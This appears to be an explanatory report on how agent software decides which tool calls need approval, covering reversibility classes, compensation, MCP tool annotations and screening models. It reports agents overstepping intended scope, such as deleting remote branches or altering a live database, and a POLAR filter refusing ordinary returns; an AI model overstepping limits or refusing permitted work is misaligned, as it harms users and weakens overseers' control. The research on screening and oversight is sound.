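# How AI agent systems decide which actions are consequential: reversibility, cost and external reach

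## Which properties make an AI agent's action consequential?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, step by step, to pursue a task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Agents fix bugs, triage customer service requests and make restaurant reservations. Most of their steps are harmless, such as searching a file for a word, but a few destroy data, spend money or communicate with strangers. Before each step, the software around the model has to decide whether to simply let it run. A consequential action is one that this software treats as needing a notice, a question, a delay or a refusal.

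### How a tool call becomes an action

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a function and supplies its arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools, gives an example that calls the function `get_weather` with one argument, the location New York. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application around the model runs the operation and sends back the result. The model then writes another request or ends its turn.

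An ordinary program therefore sits between the request and its effect and can hold the request back. The exceptions are web search and a few other tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, usually before the application receives a response. The application's developer can switch these tools on or off but ordinarily cannot screen each call.

Agents do much of their work through two kinds of interface, the shell and APIs. The shell is a text interface that lets a person or program give commands to an operating system. A single command can list the contents of a folder or erase a disk, so knowing only that an agent is using the shell is almost no help in judging the risk. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Agents use APIs to reach cloud providers, payment services and mail systems.

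The host is the application that runs the agent and forwards its tool calls, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. Some tools belong to the host, and others come from servers. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a separate program, on the user's machine or elsewhere, that offers tools to any host that follows the standard.

At an approval step, a tool call waits for a person's answer. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) identify two places for this step. The host can show a prompt before it forwards the call, or the server can put a question to the user through the host, if the host relays such questions. The Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for handling users' authorisation decisions, and its tools specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Yet when Yao and colleagues traced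 the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents, they found no approval step in the default setup of 32 of them. Sixteen of the 32 are toolkits, whose makers leave approval to whoever builds the application. The other 16 are among the 25 finished applications they examined.

### Why systems sort actions at all

A host could ask the user about every call. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes fairly close by default, reading files without approval but asking before it runs shell commands or edits files. But people stop reading the prompts. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That could mean the agent proposes sensible things, but other evidence points to inattention. Of the 16 participants in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read consent prompts carefully,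 and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away, though the sample was small and the habits self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

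It is unclear whether rising approval rates reflect fatigue or well-earned trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more, and the effort they put into their comments fitted habituation better than trust alone. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts when they were short of time.

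Anthropic's usage study reaches a more optimistic conclusion. New users of Claude Code automatically approve every action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed, and argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. That may well be right for editing code, but intervening works only if the user can still prevent or correct the mistake after noticing it, which isn't possible once the agent has sent an email.

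A host could also let an agent act without ever asking the user for approval. Anthropic's internal incident log includes examples of what can then happen. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a remote code repository, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. No attacker was involved in either case. The agents were trying to help but took more initiative than the user had intended.

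The reason to sort tool calls by consequence is that irreversible ones are rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, 0.8% appeared irreversible. This figure is rough, because Claude classified the calls and long coding sessions full of small edits weigh heavily in the sample. At that rate, a person who had to approve every call would see about eight irreversible ones in a thousand, and could lose concentration before reaching them.

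*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval design as a trade-off between fatigue and security, and identifies screening by risk as the only approach that promises to do well on both. It found no such screening in production. That finding is already out of date, since Claude Code and Qwen Code, another coding agent, each now have a mode in which a model screens calls.

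### Reversibility, cost and external reach

Screening by risk needs some account of what the risk consists of. Three properties of an action do most of the work.

Reversibility is how far someone can restore the state before the action, who can do it, and with how much effort. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the strict version. An action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

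exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that running *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. Many actions have no exact inverse but do allow compensation, a further action such as a refund that offsets the effect without bringing back the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, draw the same line: restoration returns the old state, while compensation leaves a limited difference that the user has agreed to accept.

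Cost is the money or other resources that a call commits, excluding the price of running the agent. *Revisable by Design* leaves the agent's computation and time out of its account of rollback because nothing can recover them.

An action has external reach if it affects or informs people or systems outside the user's control. The most important form is disclosure, passing information to someone outside, which nobody can take back once the recipient has read it. Deployments differ in where they draw the trust boundary, the line between the systems they count as their own and those they count as external. Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that "external" can mean anything beyond the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a screening model, trusts only the code repository in which the agent is working until the user adds more.

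Reversibility, cost and external reach are not reliable proxies for one another. Sending an email costs nothing, but the sender cannot recall it. A refundable hotel booking commits several hundred euros and reaches an outside company, but cancelling largely undoes it. Deleting the only copy of a local file is permanent, even though it is free and affects nobody else.

The one real link among these properties is between external reach and irreversibility. Disclosing information requires external reach and can't be undone, so actions that reach outsiders are irreversible more often than actions that don't. Some systems turn this tendency into a rule. *POLAR* (2026), which looks for ways to undo a proposed sequence of calls, gives a step with an external side effect a reversibility score of zero, the same as a step that irreversibly uses something up. That is correct for a message. For the hotel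 booking, it would ignore that a later action can compensate for the booking, which is what makes it tolerable, unless whoever describes the tool records it as compensable instead. The word "destructive" also mixes external reach with irreversibility. Yao and colleagues apply it to any tool that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This broad definition is reasonable for a survey but a poor guide to what the host should do about a particular call.

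Severity is how much harm follows if the action was a mistake, and it is separate from reversibility. Deleting a scratch file may be irreversible but unimportant, while shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour may be very serious even though it is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi note that a compensable action can still hurt people before any compensation arrives, so they do not let reversibility replace an assessment of severity.

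Finally, authorisation depends on what the user has agreed to, which is separate from how harmful or reversible an action is. A user may knowingly order something irreversible, and a harmless action may go beyond what the user asked for. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported agents that did more than the task required while staying inside the workspace they had permission to use. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its screening model had let through and found that, in most cases, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the model took this as permission for a far more drastic operation than the user had asked for.

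### Eight example calls

Eight calls, most of them from software work, show how the properties combine. A few involve terms that need explaining. Version control software, most often Git, keeps a history of a project's saved versions, called commits. A branch is one line of that history. A build folder holds files that a computer generates from the source code and can normally regenerate. Force-pushing overwrites a branch on a shared server with one's own copy, which removes from it any commits that colleagues added in the meantime. A production database is the live one that a service depends on, and SELECT is the standard command for retrieving records. A storage volume is a virtual disk at a cloud provider.

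An asterisk marks a score that depends on facts absent from the call itself.

| Call | Reversibility | Cost | External reach | Facts that could change the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Nothing to undo | None | None* | Where the model runs, and whether that place counts as outside |
| Editing a file under version control | Restorable* | None | None | Whether the history includes the latest version; whether anyone has edited the file since |
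| Deleting a build folder | Restorable by rebuilding* | None | None | Whether the folder holds only generated files |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | Hard to restore* | None | Colleagues* | Whether anyone kept the overwritten commits; who uses the branch |
| SELECT query on a production database | Nothing to undo* | Negligible* | None* | Whether the query triggers a function that writes; how the provider bills; where the records go |
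| Deleting a cloud storage volume by API | Irreversible* | None | None* | Whether a separate backup exists; who depends on the volume |
| Emailing a customer | Irreversible | None | Outside | None |
| Buying a 25-euro item | Compensable* | 25 euros* | Outside | Return terms; delivery charges; whether the purchase renews itself |

Half of the 24 scores carry an asterisk, and every action except the email has at least one. The SELECT query has the most, although it looks like the safest kind of database command. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a query's opening word doesn't prove that it only reads data, because the query can call functions that change data.

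Most of the missing facts concern the target, meaning the particular file, branch, database, account or person that a call acts on. Agents also get targets wrong. Anthropic's list of causes of dangerous actions includes an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. The text of such a call can look entirely proper.

An action's consequences also depend on what the agent can do next. Reading a file of passwords doesn't by itself reveal them to a stranger, but an agent that can also send email could then pass them on. The same MCP post concludes that a tool's risk depends on what else is available in the session, which a table that rates each call separately can't capture.

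### Ways to classify, and ways to be wrong

Systems classify calls in several ways and often combine them. Some use labels that a server attaches to its tools, such as MCP's hint that a tool is read-only. Rule lists match the text of a call against commands and API verbs marked in advance as safe or dangerous. For judgment in context, a model reads the call and part of the conversation, then estimates what the call would do and whether the user asked for it. Spending limits allow purchases up to a set amount. Previews show the user what an action would change, often through a dry run, which reports the action's effects without carrying them out.

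Each method can treat a harmless action as dangerous (a false positive) or a dangerous action as harmless (a false negative). Anthropic defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless actions that its screening model blocks, and the false-negative rate as the share of dangerous actions that the model lets through.

Requiring approval for more tools tends to reduce the share of destructive tools that run without it, but also to increase unnecessary prompts. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host prompted the user for each tool that its server had not labelled as read-only or non-destructive. Among pairings of the 25 applications with destructive tools, the share in which the tool runs without enforced human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Among pairings with non-destructive tools, the share in which the user is prompted would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

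Even a modest false-positive rate makes most prompts false alarms when dangerous calls are rare. Suppose eight calls in a thousand are irreversible, and a filter catches all eight but wrongly stops 5% of the others. The user then sees about 58 prompts, of which about 50 are false alarms, and goes back to approving them without reading.

Both rates also depend on agreement about which actions are dangerous, and that agreement is incomplete. Two people checked a sample of the labels that language models had assigned to tools for Yao and colleagues. They were sure of their own answer for 56 tools and disagreed with the models on five of them. In all five cases, the models had labelled the tool destructive, while the people judged it reversible or harmless.

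## What does it take for an action to be reversible?

Restoring the earlier state and compensating for a change make different demands, and exact restoration is the stricter of the two.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A complete record of that state must exist, either in a version history that whoever undoes the action can access or in a copy made before the call runs. That person or program must already be able to restore the state without anyone else's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

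Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An audit log may preserve the old value of a setting, but a user who can read the log may not have permission to change the setting. A company can restore a web page from a backup within seconds, but this doesn't undo any effects on people who read the page while it was wrong.

The conditions cover only calls that work as requested, so they don't apply when a tool malfunctions and wipes the wrong disk. Whether a call meets them also depends on who has to do the restoring. If an administrator can bring back a deleted account but its owner can't, the deletion is restorable only for the administrator.

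### The classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The examples below come from tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database engine. Git's staging area holds the changes a programmer has selected for the next commit.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Showing the staged changes | Act without asking |
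| R1, restorable | All three conditions for exact restoration hold | Making a Git commit | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the staging area | Ask every time |
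| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Running a command that writes to a database | Never act autonomously |

R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords, service availability and physical objects, even when recovery might be easy. The policy for R4 still allows an action if the user explicitly orders it.

A call is classified by its worst effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. The database command in the table is R4 because it can add one harmless row or overwrite thousands, and the change is permanent by the time the tool returns its answer. A developer can lower that class by having the software save the affected data first. The developer must declare what the software will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a call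 that discloses information.

Reversibility therefore depends partly on preparation. The same edit to a private file can be R1 on a computer that saves a copy first and R4 on one that doesn't.

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with 333 of them in R0. Of the 203 tools that can change something, only 31 are in R1, while 115 are in R4. Exact restoration is unusual by this classification, though the classes are draft judgments about tools and don't show how often agents call each one.

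### Compensation

R2 rests on an idea from database research that MCP's own hints cannot express. A transaction is a group of database operations that the system carries out completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database usually locks the data involved until the transaction ends, so one that takes hours holds up everybody else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed breaking such a transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step finishes and releases its data, and comes with a compensating step to run if the saga has to stop early. For steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ with compensations *C*₁ to *C*ₙ₋₁, the system guarantees that it will run either

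*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

for some *j* from 0 to *n* − 1. The compensations run in reverse order, starting with the latest completed step.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use airline seats to explain how compensation differs from restoration. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Two other customers then book, making 43. If the saga's reservation must be cancelled, resetting the count to 40 would erase the other two bookings. The compensating step has to subtract one instead, leaving 42 rather than the original 40.

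*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) says the purpose of compensation is to undo a transaction while leaving other people's work alone. The outcome may differ from what would have happened without the original transaction. The paper's example is a customer who returns something to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier for more stock and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the order, and whether to keep the customer on the list. A tool called `refund` could do any of this or none of it, so the fact that the tool exists doesn't show that a purchase can be compensated for on terms the user would accept.

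A compensation can also fail. It might contain a bug or need a file that no longer exists, and then running it again will probably produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe the system as stuck, because it can neither finish the saga nor abandon it. They suggest keeping a second version of the compensating step in reserve or having a programmer repair the first, which they concede is inelegant. An agent working overnight on somebody else's booking system may have neither option.

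### How compensation goes wrong at the edge of other people's systems

Database researchers could assume that the system running a saga had information about how each step behaved. Agents mostly call tools that other companies built and that reveal little about how they work. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight anomalies that can result, four of which directly concern undoing an action.

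The paper's main example is an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 100 euros over budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has spent 900 euros and has no trip.

Trofimov and Novikov use the term "uncompensated residue" for an effect, like the leftover flight, that outlasts its task. Nothing went wrong in either call, so checking each one separately would not have caught the problem. The agent could have caught it by getting both prices and adding them up before spending anything. If the seller offered holds that expire on their own, the agent could also have held the flight until it knew the price of the hotel.

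Two more anomalies come from not knowing whether a call worked. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before it gets confirmation. If the first payment went through and the agent pays again, the second payment is a duplicated effect. If the first payment failed and the agent requests a refund, the refund is what Trofimov and Novikov call an orphaned compensation. They count requesting a refund without knowing whether the payment went through as an error, even if it did, because the agent was guessing.

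When an agent doesn't know whether a payment went through, dropping the task may leave an unwanted payment in place, carrying on as if it had gone through may leave the invoice unpaid, and waiting leaves the task unfinished. In a classical database, the participants run a recovery procedure that eventually settles what happened. An outside payment service doesn't share such a procedure with the agent, so the uncertainty lasts until the service offers a way to resolve it, such as letting the agent look up the payment's status. The service might also make payments idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once, usually by using an identifier that marks both attempts as one payment.

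Whether an action is safe to repeat doesn't determine whether it can be undone. Deleting a file a second time does no further harm, though the file may be gone for good. Some actions that are harmful to repeat can be undone, as when a shop charges a card twice and then refunds both charges.

The fourth anomaly is phantom compensation. For example, an agent withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier's action stands. No compensation can undo a reaction by someone outside the system, so the only remedy is to control whether and when outsiders see the offer. Trofimov and Novikov compared the stated features of six systems for running agents or recovering from their mistakes, and found none that controls such reactions.

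### Testing whether the undo works

Waghmare and Sufi tried several undo procedures on small files, databases and web pages they had made for the purpose. They chose cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that a procedure can fail under certain conditions, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

In the file experiment, an agent edits a text file, a colleague may then edit it too, and somebody undoes the agent's edit. The researchers compared three ways to undo it. The first restores a saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, uses the saved copy to remove the agent's change while keeping later ones. They ran each combination on four versions of the file, which differed in characters and line endings.

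| Colleague's later edit | Put back the whole copy | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file, 4 of 4 | Restores the file, 4 of 4 | Restores the file, 4 of 4 |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removes only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 |

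In 12 more runs, the software could not save a copy first, and it withheld the edit each time. The runs that erased the colleague's work restored the file to its exact original contents, so a test that only compared the file before and after would have scored them as perfect recoveries.

Git showed a similar weakness. The registry puts committing in R1 because a soft reset, which moves a branch back to an earlier commit without touching the files, is supposed to undo it. The reset restored everything the researchers measured in both tests of an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but in both tests it lost the markers Git uses to record that a merge is under way. A programmer who then committed again would get an ordinary commit with no link to the other branch.

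Undoing a commit correctly also depended on timing. In both cases, if a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one commit took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this mistake.

In SQLite, creating a table and then deleting it returned the database to its original state, unless the table numbered its rows automatically. For those tables, SQLite creates an internal bookkeeping table, which remained, empty, in both test cases. Most users would accept that leftover, and this kind of difference separates R2 from R1. The result was worse when someone added a row to the new table before the undo, because deleting the table destroyed that row, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

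The R4 database command could be undone if the researchers had saved the old value first. A reverse update then restored that value in both test cases, and it also worked when someone had since edited a different row. If the same row had changed again, the reverse update left the newer value in place. SQLite's own rollback could not undo the command because the change had already been committed. Recovery therefore worked for an R4 tool under some conditions, even though it failed for an R1 tool under others.

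In the last experiment, the researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsent drafts. They used five kinds of text field, which differed in what the page saved while the user typed. They ran 46 cases in Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is built), 46 in Firefox and 20 in Safari. They repeated every case and got the same result. The table shows what came back when they used the browser's command for reopening a closed tab. Each cell covers two drafts.

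| What the page saved | Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, saved in storage tied to the tab | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, every change saved on the computer | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved on the computer | Whole draft | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Nothing | Nothing |

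When the researchers opened the page's address again instead of reopening the tab, the results were the same in all three browsers, and the whole draft returned only where the page had saved every change on the computer. The difference in the table may not be due to the browser alone, since the researchers ran Safari by hand on an ordinary desktop and the other two through automation, without a visible window.

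The registry puts closing a tab in R3. An agent that closes a Firefox tab could lose a paragraph on one website and nothing on another, and the tool's name and arguments would not distinguish the two cases.

### Looking for an undo before acting

Reinforcement learning trains agents through rewards and penalties. One of its methods, relative reachability, penalises an agent for disrupting its ability to reach other states, and Waghmare and Sufi cite it as a precedent. *Learning to Undo* (2025) later combined estimates of reversibility with rollback, and reduced the number of falls from a cliff in a simple grid game by more than 99.8%.

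For agents that call tools, *POLAR* describes a filter that looks for a way back before it lets a call run. It relies on a person, the curator, who writes down in advance how each tool that changes data can be undone. When the agent proposes a call, the filter reads the current state of the database, looks up which other calls could reverse the proposed one, and assembles them into a sequence. If the agent has proposed several calls, the search starts from the most recent. The filter then scores each undo step *u* between 0 and 1:

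- An exact inverse scores *w*, the curator's confidence in that entry.
- An undo that works only under a certain condition scores *w* if the condition holds at the time, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *w*ₗₒₛₛ), where *w*ₗₒₛₛ stands for what remains lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that has an external side effect, scores 0.

The score of a whole sequence *π* is that of its weakest step:

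*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in *π*.

The filter refuses the call if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, rebooking a cancelled airline reservation produces a new reservation number, so the new booking is a compensation and not an exact inverse. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, it would score 0.855 and the cancellation could go ahead. With a loss of 0.20, it would score 0.76 and the filter would refuse. The numbers come from the curator's judgment, and POLAR neither runs the undo sequence nor simulates the state after the action, so a sequence can pass without anyone having tested it.

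The evaluation used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Six language models attempted 150 runs in each setting, with and without the filter, and earned a reward for completing tasks correctly. With the filter, the average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. The clearest gains were in the airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by between 0.11 and 0.18. Stronger models often did worse with the filter. The reward of gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop tasks.

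Technical errors ended some runs, and the affected runs differed between the two arms. When *POLAR* compared only matching runs of the same task, the 95% interval was clearly above zero in four combinations and clearly below zero in another four.

It is doubtful that the search for an undo produced the gains. The airline rules contain no exact inverses, so a version of the filter that accepts only an exact inverse as an undo refuses almost every change. When *POLAR* tested that version with qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, the reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. The runs were separate and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the results don't show that either version is better. But if refusing nearly every change works about as well, the experiment gives no reason to credit the search. A weak model may make so many wrong changes that blocking most changes helps.

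The refusals may explain why the shop results were poor. Of 1,745 refusals across all settings, 910 occurred because the filter found no undo sequence and 833 because the call had an external side effect. In the shop, the filter most often refused returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are ordinary customer requests. Nobody checked which refused calls were harmful, so the number of mistaken refusals is unknown. But a filter that checks only reversibility can't account for the customer having asked for the return. POLAR also has a mode that asks the user for consent instead of refusing, but the surviving records were too inconsistent to compare its results.

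### Disagreement over the ratings

Both POLAR and the R-classes depend on someone correctly judging what each tool does. Waghmare and Sufi examined that judgment for 150 of the tools in their registry. Sufi reviewed the tools, approving a class for 148 and leaving two open for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class | Higher | Lower |
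|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings mostly agree on tools that change nothing and tools whose effects are permanent. They differ more on the tools in between, and most on the 31 in R1, the only class in which an agent may change something first and tell the user afterwards. Sufi moved 15 of these to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, so by his ratings the agent would have had to ask first for 30 of the 31.

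Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Under the specification, deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, but a change that happens to trigger a notification is classed by the change, not the notification. If editing a shared task automatically emails everyone who follows it, one reviewer may rate the edit and another the email. The registry and the review also rest on different assumptions about who would carry out the recovery and whether to allow for the chance that it fails.

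The match rate of about 51% does not measure accuracy, because neither set of ratings is known to be correct. Sufi is an author of the scheme he was assessing, and he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. AI also helped draft the registry, so the same error could appear in both sets of ratings and count as a match. At least one proposed rating was plainly wrong, because it put a browser search tool in R0 and overlooked an option that makes the tool write a file. No second person rated the tools, so it is not known how closely independent reviewers would agree.

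Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge these limits, and their other tests don't remove them. The classifier passed all 738 automated checks, but the expected answers came from the rules it was applying. A replay of recorded agent runs counted the calls that the classes would have held back, but didn't test whether the classes are right. Having several people rate the tools independently, with the definitions fixed beforehand, would better show how reliable the classes are. Some disputes need an experiment instead. For example, running a soft reset showed that R1 is too low for a Git commit that completes a merge, at least when that reset is the intended undo.

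## What can a tool's own labels tell an agent framework?

A host needs to know what a tool does before it can sort the tool's calls, and the developer who built the tool is usually best placed to judge that. MCP lets the developer attach labels, called annotations, to the tool's definition, which the host receives before it makes any calls. In February 2025, *Add sensitive flag for the Tool* (bilby91, 2025) suggested a single flag for tools that need heightened security. The 26 March 2025 revision of the standard introduced four true-or-false labels instead.

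### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol's schema reference calls the labels hints because they aren't guaranteed to describe a tool accurately. The table's last column shows how a host might respond, using examples from the protocol's March 2026 post on annotations.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | When it applies | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Always | If true, skip the confirmation |
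| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True | Only if the tool isn't read-only | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Only if the tool isn't read-only | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside parties or systems | True | Always | If true, check the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

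The opposite of "destructive" here is "additive", not "reversible". A tool that creates a record is additive, and one that deletes or overwrites a record is destructive. The schema's example of an open-world tool is web search, and its example of a closed-world tool is memory.

The first three hints mostly help a host decide whether to ask the user before a call. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because a web page or email that the tool returns may contain instructions that an attacker planted.

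The two tools below are written as a server would list them. `delete-user` follows an example from Nuxt, a web application framework, and `calculate_sum` is an example from the schema reference.

```json
[
  {
    "name": "delete-user",
    "description": "Delete a user account",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["userId"],
      "properties": { "userId": { "type": "string" } }
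    },
    "annotations": {
      "readOnlyHint": false,
      "destructiveHint": true,
      "idempotentHint": true,
      "openWorldHint": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "calculate_sum",
    "description": "Add two numbers",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["a", "b"],
      "properties": { "a": { "type": "number" }, "b": { "type": "number" } }
    }
  }
]
```

According to its labels, `delete-user` changes something, may destroy data, has no further effect if the agent repeats the call, and stays within a closed system. `calculate_sum` has no labels, so the host must assume the default for each one:

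```json
{
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

A host that follows the defaults has to treat an unlabeled tool that adds two numbers as one that might destroy data and reach the outside world. Each default applies separately, so if an author sets only `readOnlyHint` to true, the host must still assume that the tool reaches the outside world.

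In a blog post on the hints, Marc Nuri points out that omitting one can't make a tool look safer than it is, as long as the host follows the defaults. The omission only causes unnecessary prompts. Tool authors therefore have a reason to label their tools, but also a reason to falsely label a tool read-only.

### Whether to believe a hint

A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but asked what a host could do with a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display name but especially labels that describe what the tool does.

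The maintainers compromised on a specification that calls every annotation a hint and tells hosts to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Each host then decides how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server. The schema reference remains close to Hosmer's position, since it says hosts "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

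The case for keeping the hints is that the same label can be very useful in one deployment and useless in another. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base its approval policy on their labels, but somebody who installs an unknown server from the internet can't. Dropping the labels would have deprived the company of useful information without making the unknown server any safer.

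This only partly answers Spahr-Summers, because the host still has to decide which servers to trust. According to Model Context Protocol, most hosts trust any server the user has installed and make no finer distinctions. On these hosts, a user who installs a server just to try it also causes the host to trust all its labels, probably without knowing that they exist.

Acting on a false read-only label makes a host skip a prompt it should have shown, which is worse than the unnecessary prompt caused by a false destructive label. A host could therefore let a label from an untrusted source make it more cautious, but not less. The schema advises against even this, although a mistake would do little harm.

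### Hints and contracts

The March 2026 post distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. It argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, its author needs a contract rather than an annotation.

A developer can set a database tool's `readOnlyHint` to true, or can give the tool a database account without write permission. If a bug makes the tool attempt a deletion, the hint won't prevent it, but the database will reject it if the account is restricted. Similarly, a guarantee that a tool can't send data to outsiders has to come from network controls or a sandbox, which is an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The charter of Model Context Protocol's security group names another mechanism, interceptors, as the primary place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running.

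Hints are still useful if a host combines them with other evidence. A company might require approval for every tool with a destructive label and also block certain tools whatever their labels. But hints don't change the model itself, so a label on a calendar tool doesn't make an agent less likely to follow malicious instructions it reads in a calendar event.

### How Codex uses the labels

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always requires approval for a call to an app or MCP tool whose own annotations mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). Codex can also request approval for calls to connected apps whose annotations indicate other side effects.

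Codex's rule departs from MCP's schema, which gives the destructive hint no meaning when a tool is also labelled read-only. A host that followed the schema literally could let such a call run, whereas Codex treats the tool as destructive. This protects a user when a careless author mistakenly adds a read-only label to a tool marked destructive, but not when a dishonest author sets the destructive hint to false. The rule also depends on a tool's labels, so it doesn't settle how Codex treats a tool without them.

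A user can have Codex send its approval requests, including those for MCP tools with side effects, to a reviewing model instead of a person. The reviewer refuses calls that it rates as critical risks. It allows a high-risk call only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. If the review fails or runs out of time, the call doesn't run. OpenAI also offers a mode with no approvals but recommends against using it.

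### What four yes-or-no answers leave out

Even an honest and careful author can't say much about a tool with four hints. Two of the hints have no meaning for a read-only tool, so the four can distinguish only ten kinds of tool, two that are read-only and eight that make changes. The table applies the schema's definitions to six tools.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open world | What the labels leave out |
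|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | Yes | No meaning | No meaning | Yes | Whether the search terms reveal anything private |
| Send an email | No | No | No | Yes | That nobody can recall the message |
| Order a product | No | No | No | Yes | The price and the return terms |
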